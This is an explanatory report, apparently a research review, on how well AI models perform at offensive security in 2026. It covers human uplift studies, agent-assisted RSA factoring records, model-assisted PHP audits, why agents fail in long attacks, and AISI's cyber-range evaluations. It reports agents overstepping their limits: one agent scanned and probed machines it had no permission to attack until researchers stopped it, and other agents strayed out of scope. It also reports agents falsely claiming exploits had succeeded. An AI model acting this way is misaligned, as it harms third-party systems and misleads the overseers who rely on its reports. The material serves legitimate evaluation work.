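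The studies used different generations of models and used them in different ways, and RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the models in RAND's 2025 trial. When the commercial agent ran it on the campus contest's challenges, it scored 4,300 points, which would have placed fifth. The contest's challenges differed from RAND's, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people chatting with the 2025 models seem to have achieved much less than those models could as agents.

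The title's claim about novices is also partly an inference. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, and conclude from the simplicity of the instructions that an untrained person who could install Claude Code would have succeeded too. That is plausible, given how little the person had to do. The result is somewhat less impressive because nobody was defending the machines and because, at least once, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

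### Why guidance hurts in one place and helps in another

| Study | Task | People without a model | People with a model | Model with little or no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Open-ended test of one network, 8 hours | 26.75 points on average; 3 of 20 got inside | 65.95 points on average; 13 of 20 got inside | 76 points; did not get inside (one run) |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 new puzzles, 24 hours | Not measured separately | Most teams scored below the best agent | 4,900 points, second place; 5,700 with light help from an expert |
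| RAND (Aguirre and colleagues; Sperisen and colleagues) | Three chains of attack, up to 8 hours | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No statistically significant gain with 2025 chatbots | 2026 agents finished every challenge in under an hour each |

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that a definite condition for winning, such as a flag, keeps an agent working when it might otherwise stop after a few partial discoveries. The unguided agent in the network test had no such condition, so it had no indication that a 22nd weakness in the outer zone was worth less than a first one inside. A person who wanted to get inside could see that and redirect the effort. Models lose direction in long attacks for other reasons too, but this one alone would explain why human judgement helped more in the network test than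 in the puzzles.

The person's role also differed. In RAND's first study and in the campus contest, people used chat assistants and did much of the work themselves. In the network test, the model was an agent with its own terminal, and the person supervised it. Someone who types slowly or explains things poorly could hold back work with a chat assistant at every step, but would hold back a supervised agent much less.

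Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, compared these roles within one contest, the 2025 CSAW competition for AI-assisted players. Teams had ten days for 16 challenges and could choose how to work:

- In 17 teams, people talked with a model and ran the tools themselves. These teams solved 2.7 challenges on average.
- Two teams built agents that worked without human decisions during the run. They averaged 5.5.
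- Three teams let an agent do most of the work and stepped in when it got stuck. They averaged 7.7.

The order fits the idea that people help most at a few chosen moments, even on puzzles. In reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), the two teams with unaided agents solved none of the three challenges, while the three mixed teams solved 44% of theirs. But five teams is a very small sample. The teams also chose their own methods, and those able to build a working agent probably knew more to begin with. The averages also leave out the 16 active teams that had no valid solution to submit.

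Directing a capable model step by step through a chat window seems to waste much of its speed, but human checkpoints can still help. How much they help should depend on how often the model gets stuck, which has been happening less. In RAND's 2026 work, the person had little to do except restart things.

### Novices and experts

A model helps novices most, at least when it works as an assistant. The clearest evidence comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering. Each participant analysed two small programs and had a model's help with one, chosen at random. The model could summarise code, identify known algorithms, suggest meaningful names for functions and variables, or look for vulnerabilities. Participants could read the code but not run it.

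The researchers scored how much each person had understood and divided the score by the time taken. With the model, novices' rate rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts, whose own rate hardly changed. The model was good at recognising standard algorithms, and participants got through these up to 2.4 times faster with its help, but experts know many of them by sight. It was less reliable on unfamiliar or long code, and some experts lost time on nonexistent vulnerabilities that it reported. The 98% figure may not apply to other tasks, because participants identified themselves as novices or experts and the study used only two small programs.

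RAND's first trial shows a similar pattern, though none of it reached statistical significance. Novices gained more in completion, and those who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people enough basic knowledge or encouragement to begin and keep going.

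The benefit also shrank among the best teams at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of human-supervised AI agents attempted at least one of the contest's 36 challenges. In its briefing, Hack The Box puts the AI teams' advantage at 3.89 times on challenges of medium difficulty, but at 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box sells training to security staff, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that experts remain valuable. Teams also chose whether to enter with AI agents, and those that did may differ in other ways from those that didn't.

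Experience in using AI matters as well as expertise in security. In the campus contest, Tang and colleagues found that 64% of the players with little security knowledge but much experience of using AI reached middling or high scores. Among those with neither, only 15% solved more than one challenge. The groups are small and based on what players reported about themselves, but the gap is wide. One player with no knowledge of any of the contest's subjects used the assistant mainly to ask questions, applied the answers to the next task and came second among the complete beginners. That player said their main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. An agent that writes its own instructions also takes over much of this skill in using AI.

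In October 2026, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested nine models on the two programs from the study of novices and experts. Each model worked alone, with five runs per program. The researchers tested whether a model's average score could be more than one point below that of the earlier study's top performers, on a scale of seven. They could rule that out on both programs for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The other six models did less well. A language model graded the write-ups, and the researchers checked its grading against human experts' labels.

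Weaker models gained from better information, much as novices gain from a model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, improved substantially when Doria and colleagues gave them a richer version of the code. The improvement was clearest when the models received the whole program at once. The leading closed models showed no significant change, so a helper had little left to add for them on these two programs.

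People may contribute more on larger programs. The models collected code from all over the program and rarely went back to it, whereas human analysts followed the program's structure and returned to the same functions repeatedly. The models' approach works only while the collected code fits in their working memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a limit of one million tokens. Depending on the type of program, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large even in their more compact form, so someone or something has to decide which parts to read.

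## What have researchers and models achieved together outside test environments?

In the experiments described so far, the organisers had built the target or already knew the answer. Security researchers also use models on real problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026, two engineers working with AI agents each broke the public record for factoring large numbers, one after the other. A month later, PHP, the programming language behind most websites, needed emergency repairs after model-assisted audits found two critical flaws. Skilled people chose these problems, so the results are evidence of what experts can do with models, but only indirect evidence of what models can do alone.

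### Factoring a challenge number

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, such as 3 and 5 for 15. RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977, depends on large numbers being very hard to factor. The owner of a key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes.

In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The prizes ended long ago, but people still work on the remaining numbers. Researchers use the results to recommend safe key lengths, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Some of the numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits (binary digits). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. RSA-896 has 896 bits, which makes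 it only ten decimal digits longer.

Trying one prime after another is hopeless at this size. The number field sieve, the method behind the 2020 record and RSA-260, instead looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. A much simpler relative of the method works on 1649:

1. 41² is 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32. 43² is 1849, which leaves 200.
2. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6400, which is 80².
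3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. 41 × 43 is 1763, which itself leaves 114.
4. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1649. Dividing gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

Finding useful remainders is called sieving, and linear algebra then identifies which of them multiply to a square. Two remainders were enough to factor 1649. For RSA-260, sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, which play the same role as those remainders, and 8.3 billion of the relations were distinct.

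### Two records in 16 days

Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude on 19 September. The figures for the previous record come from Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, and those for RSA-896 from Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

| Number | Size | Date | Computing | Duration |
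|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | about 2,700 years on one processor core | a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | about 13 years on one GPU | about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 years on one GPU | ten days |

A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once, so it does far more computation in a year than an ordinary processor core.

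*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account, describes how Lu and the Devin agents divided the work. Lu chose the problem, and the method was decades old. The agents helped write and optimise code that moved the most computationally demanding parts of CADO-NFS, a free factoring program, onto GPUs. They also helped tune its settings and organise the computation. Lu stressed that this was not a new mathematical attack on RSA. Weis similarly used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, according to Eisele. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also credits Weis's project with coordinating computing capacity, not with a new algorithm.

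Lu valued the computing at about $414,000, though the work ran on spare capacity. At the same price per GPU, RSA-896 would have cost roughly $900,000, but Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis also used idle GPUs. Both engineers worked for companies with many GPUs. An outsider with the same agent and skill would have needed a large budget.

It is hard to work out how much the agents contributed. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250, or some 8,000 core-years. Lu needed 13 GPU-years, but much of the difference comes from the chips. Lu estimated that the project had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work. Sieving took more than three quarters of the GPU time, so without that saving the bill would have been over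 $3 million. The saving combines the effects of Lu's work, the agents' work and better hardware. Separating them would require an equally skilled engineer to do the same job without an agent.

Lu was also experienced, having found a factor of a number more than 25 million digits long in 2019. A different engineer set the second record with a different model, which makes it less likely that the result depended on one unusual person. But Lu published the technical account ten days before Weis finished, so Weis may have been able to borrow from it.

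Anyone with a computer can easily check the result by multiplying the two factors printed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The last three digits can be checked by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, so their product ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Although this was the most easily verified result in the field, outsiders could not establish what AI had contributed until Lu gave a technical account six days after the announcement. Lu first announced only the factor and said, perhaps as a joke, that the work had taken nothing more than "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* then reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin itself.

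### From records to real keys

Real keys are longer than these numbers, and the difficulty rises steeply with length. The usual estimate of the number field sieve's running time for a number N is

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, which is reasonably close to the factor of about 2.2 by which the two projects' GPU time differed. A 1024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2048-bit key tens of billions of times as much. The formula gives only rough comparisons, but even if it were off by a very large factor, a 2048-bit key, the minimum in current practice, would still take far more work than RSA-896.

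Factoring an older 1024-bit key, by contrast, would take thirty times the work of RSA-896, which is about 900 GPU-years, or a month on 10,000 GPUs. This fits Weis's warning, reported by Ivezic, that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of GPUs in data centres.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents went beyond adapting software. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with fewer resources. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure. Compared with the September records, this is better evidence that models can contribute ideas to an attack. But it does not show that the agents could have managed alone, because they worked under human supervision, with some of the people best able to recognise a promising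 idea.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Security researchers had reported the flaws to PHP's developers after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The developers' decision to issue emergency fixes is good evidence that the flaws were real and serious. The case is weaker evidence of autonomy, because the models may have found the flaws themselves or only helped the researchers read the code.

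People who find a flaw normally report it privately and keep the details secret until a fix is ready. This time word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

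By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. The lack of mass attacks in those five days may mean that the flaws were difficult to use at scale, or that the rapid fixes and restrictions worked.

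Audits like these can benefit the public and create a public emergency at the same time. The models helped find flaws that defenders could fix, but the fixes had to reach an enormous number of websites, and a model can't install them on machines whose owners are slow to act.

### The review behind XBOW's first place

XBOW's lead on the HackerOne leaderboard involved many more findings, across many companies' systems. Irregular cited it in 2025 as a sign that models were improving in real use, since expert security researchers had historically dominated the leaderboard. But XBOW's human reviewers contributed to the ranking along with its AI system.

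Even brief reviews of some 1,060 findings could add up to a substantial amount of work. At half an hour each, they would take 530 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. If a reviewer could confirm most findings in five minutes, the total would be about 90 hours. A company running many agents at once can also submit far more reports than one person, so the system could lead the table without being better than the best human researchers at finding difficult flaws.

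A criminal would need less of this review because they could try each suspected weakness directly, though failed attempts might alert the defender. Testers need the review because companies stop trusting those who send them many false reports.

### Unreported failures and unreported successes

Success stories don't show how often this kind of work succeeds, because an engineer whose agents fail to speed up a factoring program has little reason to announce it, and an audit that finds nothing seldom makes the news. The factoring records are valid however many other attempts failed, but they don't show what another expert with the same model should expect. The controlled comparisons of people with and without models are better evidence of that, although their tasks were smaller.

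Successes can also go unpublished. In late November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results in codebreaking. Newsroom America reported that neither company had commented, and that the claim had grown online into a rumour of a factoring breakthrough. The same article quotes a cryptographer who called a forthcoming Anthropic paper "very significant" but no threat to RSA. The rumour is not evidence of a breakthrough, but companies have reasons to withhold results that could help attackers, and people who find ordinary software flaws also keep quiet until a fix exists.

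One way round both problems is to look for a change in the total number of reported vulnerabilities. SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security* did this some months after the announcement of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. SemiAnalysis' data included quarterly counts of publicly catalogued flaws in five widely used pieces of software, among them Docker and Nvidia's GPU driver. In most of the relevant statistics, SemiAnalysis could not rule out that nothing had changed.

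The lack of a clear change is only modest evidence against a large effect. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that it was still early, that some defensive work can't yet be public, and that enough security researchers had described changes in their own work to justify watching closely. A count also gives a minor flaw the same weight as a critical one. The two PHP flaws would barely change the count, but they led major organisations to restrict their own websites.

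## Why do models fail in long attacks when nobody steers them?

Without an expert to notice when the work is going wrong, a model has to detect problems itself during an attack that may take thousands of actions. In late 2025, Irregular traced models' lack of full autonomy to three weaknesses. First, they planned poorly and tended to drift into isolated tasks that no longer served the goal. Second, they had trouble keeping track of the environment: the layout of the network, what they had already tried and how each system had responded. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so important details can be lost in a long attack. Third, they had trouble recovering from errors, which includes abandoning a strategy that leads nowhere as well as fixing a command that fails.

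Models were much better at single actions than at long attacks. Irregular found that they often wrote correct commands, interpreted logs and suggested concrete next steps against a particular service. But they could not reliably work out what to test next when an attack path was blocked.

According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved single tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a new approach after the first one failed. But it solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the long attacks, although Irregular places all four models in a similar range overall.

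### How small failure rates add up

Even a model that rarely fails at a single step will often fail somewhere in a long attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and one failed step ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p³². A completion rate of 30% then requires p to be about 0.963. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which requires p to be about 0.984. Under these assumptions, reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the completion rate.

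If a person can repair one failed step, the attack succeeds when at most one step fails, which has probability p³² + 32(1 − p)p³¹.

| Chance of success at each step | Completion without help | Completion with one repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 52% |
| 0.963 | 30% | 67% |
| 0.984 | 60% | 91% |

A single repair more than doubles the completion rate of a model that succeeds 30% of the time on its own. An attacker could get almost the same benefit by running the model three times, since three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success if the failures don't alert anyone.

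The assumption that all steps are equally hard is probably wrong. With p at 0.963, the average attempt should complete about 18 steps before its first failure, but AISI observed an average of 22. Without the three complete attempts, the average was about 18, compared with a predicted average of about 12. With so few attempts, this could be chance, but the results for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest that some steps are harder than others. It averaged 16 steps. Under the same assumptions, a model with that average would finish about a fifth of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten.

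So the failures probably cluster at a few hard steps. For a given completion rate, fixing one step helps least when failures are spread evenly, so a person's help could be worth more than the table suggests. If one step caused all the failures, fixing it would raise completion from 30% to 100%. However, a step hard enough to stop the model may also stop the person.

### Forgetting, or failing to commit

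Researchers who have read the records of failed attacks disagree about how much forgetting contributes to the failures. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 200 failed runs. Some agents found login details early but had lost them by the time they needed them. Others committed to one line of attack too soon and missed easier ones. Agents also completed separate stages but failed to combine them into a single attack.

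*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forgetting is the main problem by running two versions of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. In the older version, which used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, a person typed in the model's commands but made no decisions. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran without a person. It solved every machine in every attempt that counted. The older version never finished two of the three, though it completed about half the subtasks on them.

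The researchers then gave both versions a record of what they had already done. Neither solved more machines, but this is little evidence about the effect of forgetting. The newer version had not been repeating its searches, so there was no repetition for the record to prevent, and they tested the older version with the record only on a machine it could already solve.

Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three stalled runs, and in each the agent already had evidence that could have taken it further. On one machine, a file's name was a password. The agent found the file but mistook the decoy text inside for the password, and spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. In another run, the agent forgot it had done an analysis and repeated it, but it finally stalled because it misread a clue.

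Claude Opus 5 also stalled, on a longer target. In each of three exploratory attempts, it used up its 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. Almost all its tasks were listing what the target exposed or testing it. Two of the final records contained no attempt at exploitation, though one of those runs had lost a planned attempt when the target crashed. The model kept dividing the same two exposed services into smaller questions, but it never set itself the same task twice, so it was not simply forgetting. The unguided model in the eight-hour network test similarly kept finding weaknesses in the outer zone and never got inside.

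### Where different agents fail alike

Agents built in different ways can fail at the same kinds of task, which suggests that design isn't the main cause of failure. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 30 web challenges covering 14 kinds of vulnerability. Three were their own designs, running GPT-5, and the fourth was Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. Each solved 19 challenges. Claude Code and the most elaborate of the other three also succeeded and failed in the same categories.

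The tie slightly overstates how well the engineered agents did, because they had three tries at each challenge and needed only one success. In a single try, they solved between 15 and 18 challenges on average, while Claude Code solved 19 in its only try.

Bouchari and colleagues think the shared ceiling reflects fundamental limits in how models reason about security, but missing tools explain part of it. Three of the 11 unsolved challenges required a web browser, which none of the agents had, and the most elaborate agent had correctly recognised the flaw in all three. Another required several simultaneous actions, which the engineered agents couldn't perform because they could act only in sequence. Claude Code could have run several agents in parallel but did not work out that it needed to, which was a failure of reasoning.

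The agents also missed flaws in business logic, which are mistakes in an application's own rules, such as letting a shop's customers skip the payment page. Finding these flaws requires understanding what the site is supposed to do, but the agents searched for standard technical flaws instead. In attacks that extract information a little at a time, the record of earlier steps filled the model's limited memory, and its reasoning became less consistent.

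The most elaborate agent identified the right vulnerability in 23 challenges and exploited it in 19 of them. It therefore failed more often because it hadn't found the vulnerability than because it couldn't exploit it.

Agents also strayed from good leads, which Bouchari and colleagues call "scholar-like enumeration". In one run, an agent confirmed a usable flaw at step 9 but tried six unrelated ideas before returning to it and recovering the flag. In another, the agent had found a way past a website's filter by step 31 but never used it, and spent most of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag. That challenge appears to have needed a browser, so the agent might have failed anyway.

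### What happens after a wrong guess

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 vulnerable web services at once instead of a single target, so agents had to decide where to spend their effort and when to give up. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of six models, recovered 11 correct flags, and the others recovered five to eight. In two further scenarios, where the agent had to break into a public service before it could reach a hidden one, no model recovered more than two of the five flags.

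Rani and colleagues also studied what agents did when they got stuck. If an agent stalled or used up its allowance, their system passed its notes to a new agent. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, services that the system counted as solved (apparently a looser standard than a correct flag) took between one and two agents on average, while dead ends took between four and nine. They conclude that the new agents often repeated the same kind of exploration and did not revise the hypothesis that had misled the first one.

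The numbers of agents don't prove this, because the system kept adding agents until it succeeded or gave up, so dead ends were bound to use more. Better evidence is that giving fewer agents a larger allowance each did not consistently improve results. However, the nominal limits came to at most $4 per service, and larger token budgets did help in AISI's tests.

In one attack, five agents in a row learned more about a flaw without recovering the flag. A separate model then reviewed the fifth agent's work and suggested approaches that none of them had tried, and the sixth agent succeeded with one of these. So a model can steer a stuck attack in place of a person, although this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their system.

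### False findings and drift

An agent working alone also has to judge whether it has succeeded. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 360 runs in which three systems tried to exploit known vulnerabilities. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. In the others, the system had often guessed the answer, relied on evidence that did not support its claim, or used a route unrelated to the target vulnerability. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so the error rate may be lower today.

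Agents also sometimes fail to notice that an attack has worked. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes cases in which an agent had already gained command-line access to the target but concluded that its attack had failed. The detour that followed roughly doubled the number of rounds. On long tasks, the agent sometimes mistook its own machine for the target and searched it for the flag.

An early mistake is especially harmful because later steps build on it. In one run in *From Assistant to Agent*, the agent had to exploit a flaw in Zabbix, a monitoring program. It decided the flaw was in phpMyAdmin, a database tool, and repeatedly searched for phpMyAdmin's pages. In GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign in 2025, the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, according to Irregular, and the human operators routinely checked its output.

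Agents have more time to get lost in a long run. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mostly inexpensive models on ten practice machines, with up to 60 steps per attempt. The best model reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that they tended to get lost, and some started over or repeated commands that had already failed.

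Some agents also strayed onto systems they had no permission to attack, as the unguided model in the network test did. Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported a more alarming case, in which the target machine shut down during a run and the agent scanned the local network and began probing other machines. The researchers had to stop it. Such behavior could put a professional tester in breach of contract or the law, and it could waste a criminal's time and attract attention.

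### Which weaknesses have eased

*CyScenarioBench* tests several of the weaknesses that Irregular described. Irregular starts each scenario from a real incident, maps the attacker's choices as a branching tree, and then builds a new simulated organisation so the model can't have seen the solution. The organisations have monitoring tools, and some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model may have to deceive. The model has to plan the attack, adapt to what it finds and recover when something fails.

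Scores on this test rose quickly in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two latest models on ten scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

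By the earlier calculation, raising the success rate from 27% to 59% requires cutting the failure rate at each step by a little under 60%, almost regardless of the number of steps. This is only a rough guide because the real scenarios differ in difficulty, but it means that a model could double its success in long attacks by making fewer ordinary mistakes, without gaining a new kind of ability.

It is harder to tell which of the three weaknesses improved. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to record failures such as wrong turns, dead-end plans and loss of context, but its reports on the two models give only success rates. Better technical skill probably explains part of the rise, since GPT-6 Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

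Of the reasons models fail in long attacks, forgetting may have diminished the most. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 never repeated an identical search in the attempts by Lovelace and colleagues, but this was not due to the models alone, because the software around them stored their findings. Claude Opus 5 still had trouble choosing what to do with those findings on the longer target.

Models also remain unreliable. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reported that leading systems missed hidden ways in, varied widely between runs and struggled with long chains of actions after gaining a foothold. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period or decisions under time pressure. GPT-6 Astra did much better but still failed about four in ten attempts at the long scenarios.

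## How far do models get through a simulated network without help?

AISI's cyber ranges give the clearest public record of how far models get on their own. At the start of 2026, no model had finished any of them. By December, two OpenAI models had finished the hardest one in every completed run. AISI made the ranges harder over the same period, so the success rates understate the improvement.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

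The Last Ones, the 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours, has around 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with network access but no login details, so it has to steal credentials as it moves through the sections.

AISI records how many steps each attempt completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got. Under the protocol in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the model receives feedback on whether it has completed the whole attack, but not on partial progress. It has to assess its own progress, and stalled agents often do this badly.

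In other ways the range is easier than a real network. AISI built in a vulnerable route for models to find, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

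AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Those successes are better evidence because a complete attack also has to get through the industrial parts.

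| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts each are too few to rank these models with confidence. The two Mythos checkpoints succeeded in nine of their 20 combined attempts at The Last Ones. If they were equally good at it, the newer one would still lead by three or more successes about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The change in GPT-5.5's score could easily be chance. The results do show that two developers had models from April that could sometimes finish The Last Ones.

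### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, 40 times the cap it used for its time-horizon estimates. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. The Decoder describes an AISI chart of steps completed against tokens used, in which the curve for an older model such as GPT-4o flattens early, while the curves for the newest models climb steeply past 1 million tokens. AISI stopped GPT-4o at 10 million tokens, so it might have made progress later, though its flat curve makes that unlikely.

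A model rereads its working record each time it acts, and the rereading counts towards the 100-million-token budget, which leaves far fewer than 100 million tokens for new work. When the record grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. The model can then keep going but may lose a detail it needs later.

A large budget can partly replace a human guide because it gives the model time to drop a bad lead and try something else, if the model detects that the lead is bad.

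Spending the tokens on a single long attempt may also matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared long attempts with several shorter ones on tests outside security. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where the effects of the model's earlier actions persist. The paper did not make this comparison on The Last Ones, but the effects of earlier actions also persist in a network attack, and a new attempt has to repeat all the progress the previous one made.

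### A network with no planted way in

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Zero Energy, the network it created in response, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning its designers worked out in advance how someone might attack it and planned the defences accordingly.

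The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separately managed groups of accounts and machines, one each for everyday business, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software automatically looks for signs of attack on individual machines.

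The models started with access to the network but no account on it. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group.

AISI planted an attack route in The Last Ones, so a model that keeps searching will eventually come across something. It planted none in Zero Energy and could not be sure that one existed, so failure by every model could have meant that the network was secure. A success there proves that a route existed and that the designers and reviewers had missed it.

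| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. AISI had meant the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

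GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. Even 78% would be higher than the 60% that the newer Mythos checkpoint managed on a much easier network. AISI can't quantify precisely how much harder Zero Energy is, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

### Time and money

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run made headlines for taking 5 hours 18 minutes, and it cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. An attacker who wanted a result in about five hours could start a dozen runs and stop the rest when the first one finished, which would cost around $600 if each had spent about $50 by then. A dozen simultaneous attacks on a real network would also be much easier to notice than one.

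Some coverage compared the five hours of the fastest run with the five months of work that went into building the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it. It doesn't show how long a skilled human team would need to break in.

The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra got much further than earlier models, and its typical success on Zero Energy did not depend on a bigger token budget than they had received.

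Reliability also affects the price of a success. If every run succeeds, a success costs the same as one run, but if only 3 in 10 succeed, it costs more than three times as much on average. Running GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, which would deter almost nobody with a reason to attack a company.

### Research in the middle of an attack

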